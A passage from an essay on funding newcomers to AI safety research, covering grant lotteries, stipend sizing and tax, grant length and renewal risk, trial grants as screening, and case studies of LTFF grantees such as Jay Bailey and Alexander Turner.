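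A draw can also limit favouritism. Rebecca Kagan complained that LTFF managers were much more likely to fund people they already knew. With a draw, the people who set and apply the threshold for entry could still favour people they know. The British Academy's check includes past track record, which works for researchers with doctorates but would shut out many of the applicants that AI safety funders hope to find. A fund for beginners would need a threshold that people unknown to its managers could pass, perhaps a short piece of work that everyone does under the same conditions.

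Losing a draw may be easier to accept than losing a competition. Shah said that unlucky applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test. For a beginner with no papers, a letter confirming this might be useful evidence for the next funder. Because a draw picks winners at random, it also gives the funder a fair comparison group. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used such a group to study 88 health researchers in New Zealand.

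A lottery also removes the incentive to improve a proposal once it is good enough to enter the draw. The British Academy counts this as a benefit, since applicants and university staff no longer have to keep polishing each application. But for a beginner, working out why one project is better than another is part of learning to do research, so a funder might want to keep that incentive. A draw also encourages people to enter as often as they can, which takes almost no effort when a chatbot writes the proposal. The Academy allows one application a round and one resubmission, and an AI safety fund would need similar limits.

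Timing is the most obvious practical problem. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) gives a closing date of 5 November 2025, with results by 15 April 2026 and research starting in May at the earliest. Its grants can't pay for the applicant's own salary or time, so successful applicants presumably have another way to cover their living costs in the meantime, which someone about to leave a job to study AI safety may not have.

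A lottery doesn't need a closing date. A fund could give each application a 40% chance of success as soon as it passes the check, and tell the applicant the result the same day. This would make its budget less predictable. With 100 such applications, the fund would make 40 grants on average, but about a quarter of the time it would make fewer than 35 or more than 45. At $30,000 each, it would have to keep at least $150,000 in reserve to cover ordinary variation in the number of grants.

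## Setting the amount, the length and the conditions

The LTFF usually offered new, unproven grantees about 70% of what it thought they could earn in industry. Caleb Parikh described the method in the fund's report on its grants from 2022 and early 2023. The fund manager estimated the industry salary for similar work in the place where the person would spend the grant. For someone who could earn $120,000 a year, 70% is $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. The manager then compared the result with the applicant's request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager might adjust the request based on factors such as the person's track record, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

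Modest applicants could therefore lose out. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* (2022), Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Australia, described agonising for days over how much to ask for. Bailey finally gave the fund figures for 50%, 75% and 100% of current contractor pay. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing. Bailey then published the whole application, because seeing other people's numbers would have made it much easier to write.

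Parikh wanted to pay people fairly and let them change careers without a huge sacrifice, but he also wanted to save money and discourage "grifters". He wrote that many grantees could have worked in big tech or finance, and that some could have earned over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A guest fund manager said the rule was flexible. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it or more. The manager also considered local living costs, whether the person had a family, and how good the research was.

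A pay cut deters people who mainly want the money only if the grant is less than they could otherwise earn. If a manager overestimates what a beginner could earn, a grant of 70% of the estimate may be more than the beginner has ever made.

A lower percentage would fund more people. At 50%, the six-month grant in the example costs $30,000, so $210,000 pays for seven people instead of five. But the people put off by the lower amount will tend to be those with the best alternatives. Bailey wasn't sure about accepting 50% but was glad to take 75%.

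### Why not pay academic salaries?

A reader of the 2023 report asked why the fund compared its grantees with people in industry when most grantees seemed to be doing academic research. The reply was that universities attract professors partly with prestige and tenure, which a fund can't offer, so it has to compete with money. The reader had cited the University of California's salary scale for academic pay, but other commenters looked up individual computer science professors and found one earning about $150,000 and another earning more than $300,000.

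The reply is convincing for someone who could soon be a professor, but many of the fund's grantees were closer to graduate students. A PhD also provides a supervisor and a degree, so a fund might have to pay more than a PhD stipend to compete, though probably not $84,000 a year. The best benchmark is what the applicant would otherwise do, which for a software engineer is usually an industry job.

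### What the money is worth after tax and insurance

The LTFF's grants came without health insurance, an office or administrative help. Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked people who lived on grants how they managed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher in the United States, answered that a dollar of grant income was worth considerably less to him than a dollar of salary, even before counting an employer's benefits, because an employer pays part of the payroll taxes. He also paid for his own health plan, disability insurance and retirement savings.

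Another commenter guessed that an employer who pays a $50,000 salary spends $75,000 to $100,000 in total. Even at the lower figure, a grant of 70% of the salary is only 47% of what the employer would spend. If the extra costs are a quarter of the salary, the grant is 56% of the total.

Some funders will allow for pensions, insurance and taxes. Ben Williamson, who had received three grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund (a sister fund of the LTFF), found its pay generous and thought part of it was meant for these costs. He guessed that its managers would happily add 10–20% if this made a grantee more productive or the project easier to sustain. An applicant who forgets to include these costs may not get money for them, since a manager is less likely to raise a request than to cut it.

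Tax makes a bigger difference in some countries. In Wagner's thread, recipients in the United States and Britain reported owing income tax on their grants, but one in Brazil had asked a tax lawyer and found that his LTFF research grant was exempt. Another wrote that Sweden exempts such grants if the funder pays them as a lump sum. Bailey concluded that full-time university students in Australia can receive a scholarship tax-free but people studying independently can't. If a country would take 30% of a salary and nothing from a grant, a grant at 70% of that salary leaves the same take-home pay. The accounts above come from individuals in 2022, and the rules may have changed.

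### A few hundred dollars, three months or a year

The table uses the same $120,000 salary as before for the two stipends.

| Grant | What the recipient can do | What the funder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred dollars for computing | run a small experiment alongside a job or degree | whether the person finishes a small project |
| Three-month stipend, $21,000 | take a course, replicate a published result or explore possible jobs | how fast the person learns and whether they can organise their own time |
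| One-year stipend, $84,000 | attempt original research and recover from a false start | whether the person can choose a problem and see it through |

BlueDot's small grants once covered only the first kind of help. BlueDot expected most to be between £50 and £1,000, and usually wanted promising early results before paying near the top of that range. The money could pay for computing, research papers, software or participants in an experiment, but not for the recipient's own time. A recipient who keeps a job risks very little on such a project. The funder also risks little, but doesn't learn how the person would cope with months of full-time work alone.

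Three months is long enough for a well-defined goal. In March 2023 the LTFF gave a mathematician $5,300 to spend three months on machine learning, and the recipient planned to replicate an interpretability paper in that time.

Three months is a poor length for anyone who hopes to continue on another grant. The LTFF took an average of 54 days to decide on an application. A grantee who allowed that long for a decision would have to reapply on day 37 of a three-month grant, with about five weeks of work to show. They would have about four months of work to show on a six-month grant and about ten months on a one-year grant.

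A longer grant also gives people time for more than one attempt. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used a year of funding from Coefficient Giving in 2020 to spend six months at each of two research groups working on AI governance. But a year costs as much as four three-month grants, so a funder who gives it to someone unknown can't use that money to try three other people. The guest manager said the LTFF liked to pay for about six months of alignment research and then keep funding the person if they were doing well.

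In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey argued for much longer grants, of two to five years. Grantees would write fewer applications, funders would read fewer, and both could plan ahead. Carey thought the largest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older or have children. Funders may overlook this because they usually have permanent jobs. Carey also thought providing security might cost funders less than raising pay, since many grantees would return money they turned out not to need.

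Carey mainly had in mind capable people with substantial track records, some of whom had never been refused a grant but still had to apply every year. The argument is weaker for a beginner, who might discover in the third month that research doesn't suit them. A funder could give a beginner some of the same security by promising two months' extra pay if it decides not to renew. That would cost the funder $14,000 for the grantee on $42,000.

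Short grants can also be too small for the job. JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, urged funders to pay for a project in full or reject it. Otherwise, he argued, they give it too little "to see how it goes" and are disappointed when it goes badly. His complaint is fair when a funder cuts a project's budget but not its scope. If the funder and recipient agree on a smaller project with its own goal, the recipient has a reasonable chance of achieving it.

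### Payment, reports and changes of plan

How a funder pays determines who bears the risk. Under its earlier small-grants programme, BlueDot Impact approved particular costs in writing and reimbursed people afterwards, usually within five working days of a claim. BlueDot therefore paid only for what people actually spent, but recipients needed the cash first, and few people could cover six months' rent that way. BlueDot's current Rapid Grants are paid as a lump sum, from which the recipient may lose a little in transfer and currency fees. A lump sum is also safer for the recipient if the funder later runs short of money.

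The reporting duties depend on the size of the grant. BlueDot Impact asks Rapid Grant recipients for a short report within 60 days of finishing. People on its larger Career Transition Grants send brief weekly updates on what they have produced and learned, attend regular check-ins and write a report at the end. BlueDot Impact may also ask them for a follow-up later. If an update takes half an hour to write, that is 13 hours over six months, which is worth it for regular attention from someone outside the project. Staff would need seven hours a week to read the updates if half of the 84 recipients so far were active at once and each update took ten minutes.

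Some recipients would rather not appear on a public list of grants. In the period covered by the 2023 report, 52 LTFF grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave them out of the report. According to one commenter, the application form promised that the fund wouldn't hold such a request against an individual.

Plans often change, and a good grant agreement allows for this. Bailey planned to keep studying reinforcement learning, but switched after a couple of months to transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The switch was easy because the original plan had set aside time for a subfield that Bailey would choose later, and Bailey probably wouldn't have got into MATS without switching. Bryce Cai, whom Coefficient Giving funded to work through introductory AI safety projects, received an internship offer from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Coefficient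 let him drop the original plan, and the internship became a full-time job.

BlueDot expects people on Career Transition Grants to revise their plans and discusses the changes with them at check-ins, but Rapid Grant recipients need written approval before any material change. The difference is sensible because a Rapid Grant often pays for a particular project or trip, while the larger Career Transition Grants pay for a person's time.

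Coefficient Giving required recipients to report any other income they received during the grant period, and could then change the grant's amount or length. MATS paid Bailey a stipend, so counting the weeks spent there towards Bailey's LTFF grant would have meant being paid twice for the same work. Bailey planned to add six to eight weeks of study after MATS, or to repay the LTFF money if a better opportunity came first.

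BlueDot Impact doesn't allow people on a Career Transition Grant to hold any other job, even part-time. This keeps them focused, but it also stops them from working one day a week for their old employer as a fallback. Coefficient Giving was more flexible. It supported one recipient, Robi Rahman, through four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree.

If someone on a Career Transition Grant finds a full-time job, BlueDot wants the remaining money back. "Remaining" could mean the share for the unused months or whatever the person hasn't spent. Under the first reading, someone who takes a job four months into a six-month, $42,000 grant would return $14,000. But they may have much less than that left if they spent more than their monthly share at the start, on a deposit or a laptop.

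Recipients also have to live somewhere the funder can send money. BlueDot excludes 23 countries, including several where low living costs would make a stipend last longer, and sanctions may rule out other recipients.

BlueDot Impact calls its larger award a fellowship grant, and its agreement says the recipient is not an employee, worker or contractor. The recipient has to work out any tax owed. In the United States, someone without an employer usually can't claim unemployment insurance when the grant ends.

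### When the grant isn't renewed

In Wagner's thread, Byrnes argued that getting a grant one year is strong evidence that you can get one the next, because you will have more experience and better connections. Linchuan Zhang replied that this is less true of a first grant, because funders often pay someone to test whether a new field suits them, and the test can be worthwhile even if the person has only a 20% chance of being outstanding. Zhang strongly encouraged people on three-month or one-year grants not to think of their funding as equal in security to an ordinary job.

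Zhang's point matters most for beginners. A fund that makes 250 grants a year can tolerate most of them failing, so a grant may be a good bet for the fund but a bad one for a recipient who has only one career and resigns from a job to take it.

A recipient who does well can also lose funding because the fund is short of money. Byrnes mentioned this possibility in August 2022 but thought it unlikely for the main causes that effective altruists support. FTX collapsed three months later, and by July 2023 the LTFF was holding back grants it would otherwise have made. When the LTFF closed in 2026, EA Funds moved almost all of the fund's applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and planned to distribute much of the remaining money there. This was considerate, but people who had expected a decision from the LTFF now depended on a new process with other donors.

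Hepburn has described losing sleep while waiting for a renewal decision from someone on the other side of the world, with funding already gone, and worrying about when it would be rude to send another email. An acquaintance of Hepburn's worked for a year on a grant, reapplied and was turned down, which Hepburn compared to being "fired by someone I have never met", without severance pay. Hepburn eventually closed AI Safety Support, partly to avoid having to apply for funding again.

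Several other people then told Hepburn about bad experiences. Some had given up their work or left the field despite earlier funding, which shows that a funder can lose people it has already paid to train. These accounts can't show how common the problem is because, as Hepburn recognised, people with complaints were more likely to get in touch.

Hepburn mainly wanted certainty, because a decision on day 85 of a promised 90 is easier to live with than one on day 35 of a promised 30. Hepburn asked for fixed rounds with deadlines that funders could easily meet. Another participant objected that some of the most valuable grants need a quick answer, and that applications vary too much in difficulty to fit a single timetable. Hepburn advised applicants to set their own final date and withdraw if they had heard nothing by then.

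### Should anyone leave a job for a year's funding?

Oliver Habryka has advised that nobody should quit a job for a promise of one year's funding. He was writing in a LessWrong discussion where another user had argued that funders should give money freely to talented young researchers who can't yet prove themselves, and a member of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had mentioned its career programme. Habryka said he would mostly advise people against large career changes that rely on Open Philanthropy's money. Changing careers usually takes longer than a year, he wrote, and funding for a second year might depend on whether the recipient's work suited the funder's politics and reputation. He told people to try to negotiate two or three years of funding, or to find another funder who would support them if the first one stopped. He would also largely discount any promise of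 future grants or an "exit grant" from Open Philanthropy or most other funders.

Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone, the organisation Habryka runs, so he wasn't a neutral observer. He acknowledged that his account of the funder's motives was partly speculation, and another participant thought he was generalising too much from a few cases.

But his practical advice doesn't depend on the funder's motives. The staff member agreed that people should expect only one grant, and said the programme sometimes told independent researchers that it was unlikely to renew. They disagreed about what happens after the grant ends, though neither gave figures. The staff member guessed that most recipients could find paid work in less than a year. Habryka thought that few organisations doing good work had money to hire, and that people who ran short of money would end up at the large AI companies.

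People who are easy to employ have good reason to accept the risk of living on a grant. A parent of two in Wagner's thread, who had always had a full-time job, was very afraid of doing so but came to think the fear wasn't rational. Recruiters wrote often, former employers had asked this person to come back, and the commenter thought the chance of finding a full-time job within a week or two of a grant ending was better than 90%. The same commenter suggested asking for a sabbatical to keep the old job open. Byrnes pointed out that ordinary jobs aren't secure either, and that someone who leaves on good terms can apply for the same kind of work again. Williamson, who was early in his career and had few responsibilities, thought the skills and exposure he gained made up for the stress.

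They expressed this confidence in August 2022, so a software engineer thinking of resigning now should check how quickly similar people are getting hired. The risk is also much greater for someone whose visa or family's health insurance depends on the job. Byrnes himself stayed in his old job until his first one-year grant was final.

### What to settle before resigning

Anyone about to leave a job for a grant should get the funder's side of these terms in writing:

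- **Approval.** Has the funder signed the agreement and finished its checks, and on what date will it pay?
- **Take-home amount.** How much is left after tax, transfer fees, insurance and retirement savings?
- **Payment.** Will the money come as a lump sum, in instalments or as reimbursement, and does this change the tax?
- **Changes of plan.** Which changes need approval, and who gives it?
- **Other income.** Would part-time work or another stipend reduce the grant?
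- **Repayment.** If a job comes early, does the recipient return what is in the bank or a share based on the months left?
- **Renewal.** Is it possible at all, and by what date will the funder decide?
- **Funding risk.** If the funder closes or runs short, which payments has it already committed to make?
- **Publicity.** Will the funder publish the recipient's name and project?
- **A way back.** Will the employer agree to a sabbatical, and if not, how many months of savings will be left when the grant ends?
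- **A date to start looking for work.** This should be early enough to find a job before the money runs out, even if a renewal looks likely.

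## Using the grant period as a test of the person

A funder that can't rank beginners from their applications can screen them by giving many of them grants of a few months and using what they do in that time to judge whether to support them further. It then extends the grant, helps the person move to something that suits them better, or stops. Screening works only if promising people behave differently from the rest during the grant and someone at the fund is watching.

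### What a short trial can save

Suppose 100 people apply, and ten of them would become good researchers with enough support. The fund can't tell which ten. Supporting one person fully costs $150,000, which the fund can pay at once or split into a $30,000 trial and a further $120,000 if the person passes. The table compares paying everyone in full, using a fairly good trial, and using a weaker one. The figures are made up.

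| | Everyone gets $150,000 | Good trial | Weaker trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects who pass | – | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Others who pass | – | 18 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Chance that someone who passes is good | – | 31% | 14% |
| Chance that someone who fails is good | – | 3% | 7% |
| Total cost | $15 million | $6.12 million | $8.04 million |
| Cost per good researcher found | $1.5 million | $765,000 | $1.34 million |

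The percentages come from multiplying odds. Before the trial, the odds that a person is good are 1 to 9, or 10%. In the good trial, 80% of good prospects pass and 20% of the others do, so good prospects are four times as likely to pass. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. A fail divides the original odds by four, giving 1 to 36. In the weaker trial, good prospects are only one and a half times as likely to pass as the others, so a pass raises the estimate from 10% to just 14%.

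A trial that didn't help the fund tell good researchers from the rest would be worse than no trial. If half of each group passed, each good researcher would cost $1.8 million, because the fund would have paid for 100 trials and then dropped half the people at random.

Even the good trial loses two of the ten. Keeping them by paying everyone in full would have cost another $8.88 million, or $4.44 million each. That is too much if a researcher is worth $1–2 million, as one LTFF manager guessed, but very cheap for one of the rare few whom the manager valued at a hundred times as much.

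Screening is also less useful when the applicants are stronger. If 30 of the 100 would become good researchers, the good trial screens out six of them, and keeping those six would cost only $1.24 million each. A fund might reasonably skip the trial for people who have already done well under a mentor.

The saving also depends on the fund having money for the second stage. If it can continue only 13 of the 26 people who pass, it ends up with four good researchers at a cost of $1.14 million each. Recipients of LTFF grants ran into this kind of shortfall in 2023 and again in 2026, though another funder can sometimes take over. BlueDot Impact could run both stages, since its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 and its Career Transition Grants start at that amount.

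The LTFF screened people informally. One of its managers said the fund didn't expect to renew most grants to individuals, because they were for a career change or a single project, and that it set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but not to continue funding them after they failed. Some first grants were very small. In July 2022 one person got $1,000 to find out whether technical AI safety suited them, and the following February the fund gave the same person $5,000 to work on an experiment that an established researcher had proposed.

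### Jay Bailey's grant and the year that followed

The LTFF awarded Jay Bailey $79,120 in June 2022 for six months of study. Bailey had three and a half years' experience as a software engineer, a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th, and half an online course in machine learning.

Bailey began by asking people, including some at the laboratories where Bailey hoped to work, to criticize the study plan. They cut a lot of unnecessary preparation from it. Bailey had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before touching PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, but needed far less. Bailey instead learned the mathematics alongside the programming, with tutors for mathematics, reinforcement learning and the curriculum of a machine learning bootcamp.

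After five months, Bailey had reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, finished about three-quarters of the bootcamp curriculum and built a transformer from scratch. ARENA's online course used Bailey's explanation of one algorithm as teaching material. The switch to transformers had helped Bailey get a place at MATS to do research under Owain Evans.

The grant looked less impressive when viewed week by week. Bailey had planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20, and often felt that little was getting done. A funder who judged the grant by hours worked in its second month might have been disappointed.

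By the end, there was good evidence that Bailey learned fast, took advice, abandoned a plan when the field moved and kept working without a boss. Admission to MATS added the opinion of people who had compared Bailey with many other applicants. But nearly everything Bailey had done before MATS was study or replication, where somebody already knows the answer, so it gave little indication of how well Bailey would do original research, or in which subfield.

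Bailey writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024) that MATS was less productive than hoped. The projects weren't ready when the participants arrived, and Bailey spent time trying to get better at mathematics when engineering was the stronger skill. Bailey then moved into interpretability, accepted funding for a six-month project and applied to MATS again under a different mentor. The application included a two-week research sprint with a teammate. After a week, the teammate was clearly doing most of the work, and the two agreed to continue separately. Bailey gave up a couple of days later after realising that interpretability research was a poor fit.

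Unfortunately, the six months of funding were already in place. At the rate used earlier, $42,000 for six months, a two-week sprint costs about $3,200, so a funder could pay for one before committing to the rest.

Bailey's project with Joseph Bloom started badly. Bailey had trouble getting the software to run, struggled to put in the hours and put off asking Bloom for information, thinking that a smarter person wouldn't need it. They eventually found an arrangement that worked, in which Bloom listed engineering jobs he would otherwise have had to do himself and Bailey did them. Bailey explains this by comparative advantage. If Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research but only twice as productive at engineering, they get more done when Bailey takes the engineering. In late 2023, the UK government's AI safety task force hired Bailey.

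A funder looking only for interpretability researchers would have been right to fail Bailey but wrong to conclude that the field had no use for Bailey. In the worked example, the 74 people who fail include only two good researchers, but they may also include several good engineers or managers. A fund can spot some of them if it asks what each person is good at, not only whether they passed.

### Alexander Turner's successive grants

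The LTFF first funded Alexander Turner in 2019, when he was a third-year PhD student who supported himself by teaching and wanted time for alignment research. He had already designed a method for limiting an AI system's side effects by penalising the system for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

Oliver Habryka recommended Turner's grant although he thought this kind of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment. Some researchers he consulted agreed with him. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited, and he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that without them he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. He was endorsing the way Turner worked, not the research direction.

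Several more grants followed.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $30,000 | when and why AI designs would seek power |
| 2021 | $30,000 | a formal account of avoiding side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | a supplement to a 12-month research fellowship |
| March 2023 | $115,411 | research by Turner and his team on controlling a network from inside |
| April 2023 | $220,000 | a year of full-time research |

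In 2023 Habryka still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the directions Turner chose, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept finding more of interest than Habryka expected from an approach Habryka had thought would be fruitless. Habryka wanted to reward this more than work whose effects he could already predict, because it suggested he had been at least partly wrong.

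An unexpected success is a good reason to renew a grant. An evaluator learns little about a researcher when a project fails as expected, but a success the evaluator thought unlikely should count for much more. The 2023 team grant produced such a success. Turner's team worked on steering vectors, which change how a language model writes without retraining it. They recorded a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activity as it produced new text. Habryka thought the field should be doing many more obvious experiments like this.

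The amounts exaggerate how much the fund increased its support after each success. The early grants topped up a student's or fellow's income, while the $220,000 paid for a whole year. Turner was also at a university for much of that time, so the early grants showed little about how he would do alone. By April 2023 he was an established researcher. He later joined Google DeepMind, and MATS's *Team Shard* now lists him as an independent researcher and mentor.

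Rising grants aren't always a sign of screening, either. John Wentworth received $35,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 and $180,000 in September 2022, but the fund's *May 2021* (2021) already credited him with "a huge amount of high-quality work". Max Kaufmann's grants are closer to the worked example. The fund gave him $7,000 in April 2022. That November it gave him $20,000 for four months, partly to test whether research suited him, and in March 2023 it gave him $45,000 for nine months, to work with Owain Evans and others. The last two grants both come to $5,000 a month, so the fund was paying for more time at the same rate.

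The fund sometimes planned in advance how it would assess a grantee who applied again. In 2019 Habryka had read only a little of another researcher's work when he recommended a grant to give her time to find a suitable role. He wrote that if she asked for more money in six months to do independent research, he would first want to read much more of her work and discuss with her how she had chosen her research questions.

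### How a trial can mislead

A few months may be too short for a good researcher to show anything. Suppose 10 of 100 grantees are good researchers, who each have a 50% chance of getting a result worth showing in any three months, and the other 90 each have a 10% chance. A three-month trial would miss about five of the good researchers, a six-month trial two or three, and a year-long trial fewer than one. But longer trials cost more and let more of the other 90 through, about 31 in a year compared with nine in three months. Progress in learning is easier to see in a short trial than progress in research, because someone who is studying should be able to do something new every few weeks.

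Some good work never becomes output that people outside the project can find and assess. While waiting for a project at MATS, Bailey and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help people make models more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision. Apollo Research later showed an improved version of the idea at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

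Bailey's work for Bloom was also hard to see from outside. Bailey says the analysis in their joint post was essentially all Bloom's, though Bailey had made or improved many of the figures. A funder reading the post could easily have missed how much of Bloom's time Bailey had saved. Funders can address this by asking to see unpublished work in confidence and asking collaborators what the person contributed.

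Funders still need to ask for visible results. Habryka worried that some people would apply for LTFF grants because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. But if renewal depends on a paper, a sensible recipient will choose a project that is sure to produce one.

Polished work can also be less valuable than it looks. One of Turner's papers on power-seeking earned a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and his thesis contained 281 theorems. In 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the work but sometimes fantasised about retracting that paper, because readers might think it could predict how real trained systems would behave. Habryka thought the research had been worth doing, but he too regretted its formal presentation, which had led people to read too much into the results. A funder who counted conference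 papers would have rated the work highly and missed this problem.

Polished work is an even weaker signal now that AI can produce it. The Robertson Trust has already had to deal with AI-generated applications, and recipients can also use AI to write their grant reports and most of the code for a standard replication. In 2022, rebuilding a transformer from scratch was decent evidence of skill. Today, a funder would learn more from a half-hour call in which the recipient explains why an experiment failed and what they would try next than from either the report or the code.

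### Testing people alone for jobs in teams

Most research jobs are in organisations, where people have colleagues, a manager and usually a project that someone else helped to choose. A stipend for independent work provides none of these. A grantee may be unable to choose a problem alone but do excellent work on one that a manager has chosen, or may thrive alone but be a difficult colleague.

Suppose five of the ten good prospects in the example work well alone and four of them pass, while the other five need colleagues and only two of them pass. Six good researchers then pass the trial instead of eight. If 18 people outside those ten still pass, the cost per good researcher rises from $765,000 to $980,000. If a desk in a shared office, a mentor or a teammate brought the number back to eight, the fund could spend up to about $17,000 more per person on this and still lower its cost per good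 researcher.

One month in the right place can make a large difference. In *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI*, a researcher describes arriving at ARENA after more or less giving up on forming a coherent view of the dangers of AI. Conversations there led to some ideas over the first half of January. An evaluations researcher from Apollo Research, who worked in the same office, then offered to spend a weekend helping build a first version of an experiment. It worked well enough to suggest the next steps, and the writer had a manageable research project. If the same person had spent that month alone at home, a funder might have seen no project.

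This fits Thomas Larsen's view that Bloom would generally get more done in a job than alone. Another LTFF manager said it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues were keener on independent research, partly because they worried about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities.

Larsen is probably right about the average beginner, but some beginners may still be worth funding. Entry-level jobs in AI safety have been so competitive that a rejection is weak evidence that someone couldn't do the work. One participant in a discussion with the fund's managers pointed out that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors. Some people can therefore manage without one, though nobody has counted those who tried and gave up.

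The same manager who doubted independent work thought it could be a bridge to employment. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale, and internships take a lot of supervisors' time. A grant lets a risky candidate build a portfolio first. On this view, the funder tests the candidate for the employer, so the trial should be as much like the job as possible. A future research engineer might spend part of the grant fixing someone else's code and taking instructions, as Bailey ended up doing for Bloom.

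### What to look for at one month, three months and the end

BlueDot Impact has published the most detailed account of how it monitors grant recipients. In the spring of 2026, it asked people on Career Transition Grants to write each week about what they had done, whom they had talked to and what they had learned, and it held a more structured conversation with them every three months. It told applicants to plan for an active process, "Not six months alone with a laptop." It now also asks what evidence they gathered, how they are doing against their milestones and what decisions they need to make. These newer questions are better for screening, because almost anyone can report meetings and reading.

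Sending the updates on time is weak evidence of promise. If 95% of good prospects send every update and 85% of the others do, a complete set raises the estimated chance that a grantee is a good prospect from 10% to only 11%, but a missing update lowers it to under 4%. The content of the updates matters more than whether they arrive, especially when a funder reads several weeks of them together and looks for changes.

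These are reasonable signs to look for in a six-month grant:

| When | Raises the estimate | Lowers it | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | has finished something small; has changed the plan after criticism | has only read and prepared; can't say what the main obstacle is | find a tutor or adviser; help with a technical problem |
| Three months | has a result that someone else can check; dropped an idea for a good reason | is stuck on the same obstacle despite help | narrow or change the project; say how likely a renewal is |
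| End | taught a specialist something; a collaborator wants to work with them again | has only more preparation to show, or can't explain the results | fund more, redirect or stop |

One month is usually too early to stop. An LTFF manager observed that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience, so good and bad prospects may both start slowly. In the first weeks on Bloom's project, Bailey didn't know how to begin. In a weekly update this would have looked like laziness, and Bailey also blamed a general lack of productivity. An adviser might have found the problem much sooner by asking, "What exactly did you sit down to do on Monday?"

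By three months, the funder can see whether help made a difference. A grantee who was stuck in the first month but moved quickly once they had a tutor is a better prospect than their early updates suggested. If someone has had a tutor, a smaller project and a collaborator and is still stuck in the same place, they should probably try a different kind of work, and they still have time within the grant to do that and to start applying for jobs.

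An evaluator needs something to compare the results with when a grant ends. Because Habryka had written down his doubts in 2019, he could later say that Turner had surprised him. A fund manager could spend five minutes at the start of each grant recording what good, ordinary and poor results would look like. Without that record, it is easy to decide afterwards that one had more or less expected whatever happened.

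The LTFF couldn't have done much of this, given the workload Bergal described. It must have learned much of what it knew about recipients from their next applications, and people who had given up or found other work had no reason to apply again.

Close monitoring may lead recipients to hide their problems. Bailey was reluctant to admit confusion even to Bloom, a collaborator, and a recipient has far more reason to hide it from a funder who will decide on the next $120,000. BlueDot's point of contact both gives advice and assesses progress, which makes this concealment harder to avoid. A fund could have one person advise the recipient and another decide on renewal, or promise that problems the recipient reports in the first two months won't affect the renewal decision.

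Recipients can also decide in advance what would make them stop. Bailey's rough rule was to leave the field after failing to find a job in it and being turned down for funding twice.

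## What became of recipients

A funder has to find out where recipients are working years after their grants end to learn whether small grants bring people into AI safety. Hardly anyone has done this for a whole group of recipients. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers two early rounds, is the fullest public attempt for the LTFF. MATS has surveyed some of its graduates, who generally lived on grants from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Most other evidence comes from cases that funders chose to publicise.

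### Sempere's review of the early grants

Sempere evaluated the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 to test whether the effective altruism movement could evaluate more of its own projects. Recipients had had at least two years to produce something by the time of the evaluation. Sempere searched briefly for each of them on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and consulted few other people, because a fuller investigation would have taken much more effort.

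The two rounds contained 28 grants. Sempere left out five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 as follows.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
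| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Each grant was judged by whether the recipient had achieved what the fund was paying for or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If the six with unknown outcomes did too, the share is 74%. Ignoring those six gives 65%, but this assumes that people who left little trace online did as well as everyone else. Counting the five omitted grants as unknowns widens the range to 39–79%.

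The grants with unknown outcomes were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000. Between 41% and 76% of the money went to grants that met expectations. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table indicates unless one counts dollars and treats every unknown grant as a failure.

Sempere followed up on some of the grants and found that several recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Sempere's first instinct had been to treat a lack of public information about a grant as a bad sign, but a quick search can confirm a success much more easily than a failure.

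Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost to the fund at about seven cents a view and judged that the grant had gone better than expected, though he noted that it mattered more whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some broader change. The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, which survived until it could support itself. Sempere judged that this grant had gone as expected, relying mostly on the organiser's account.

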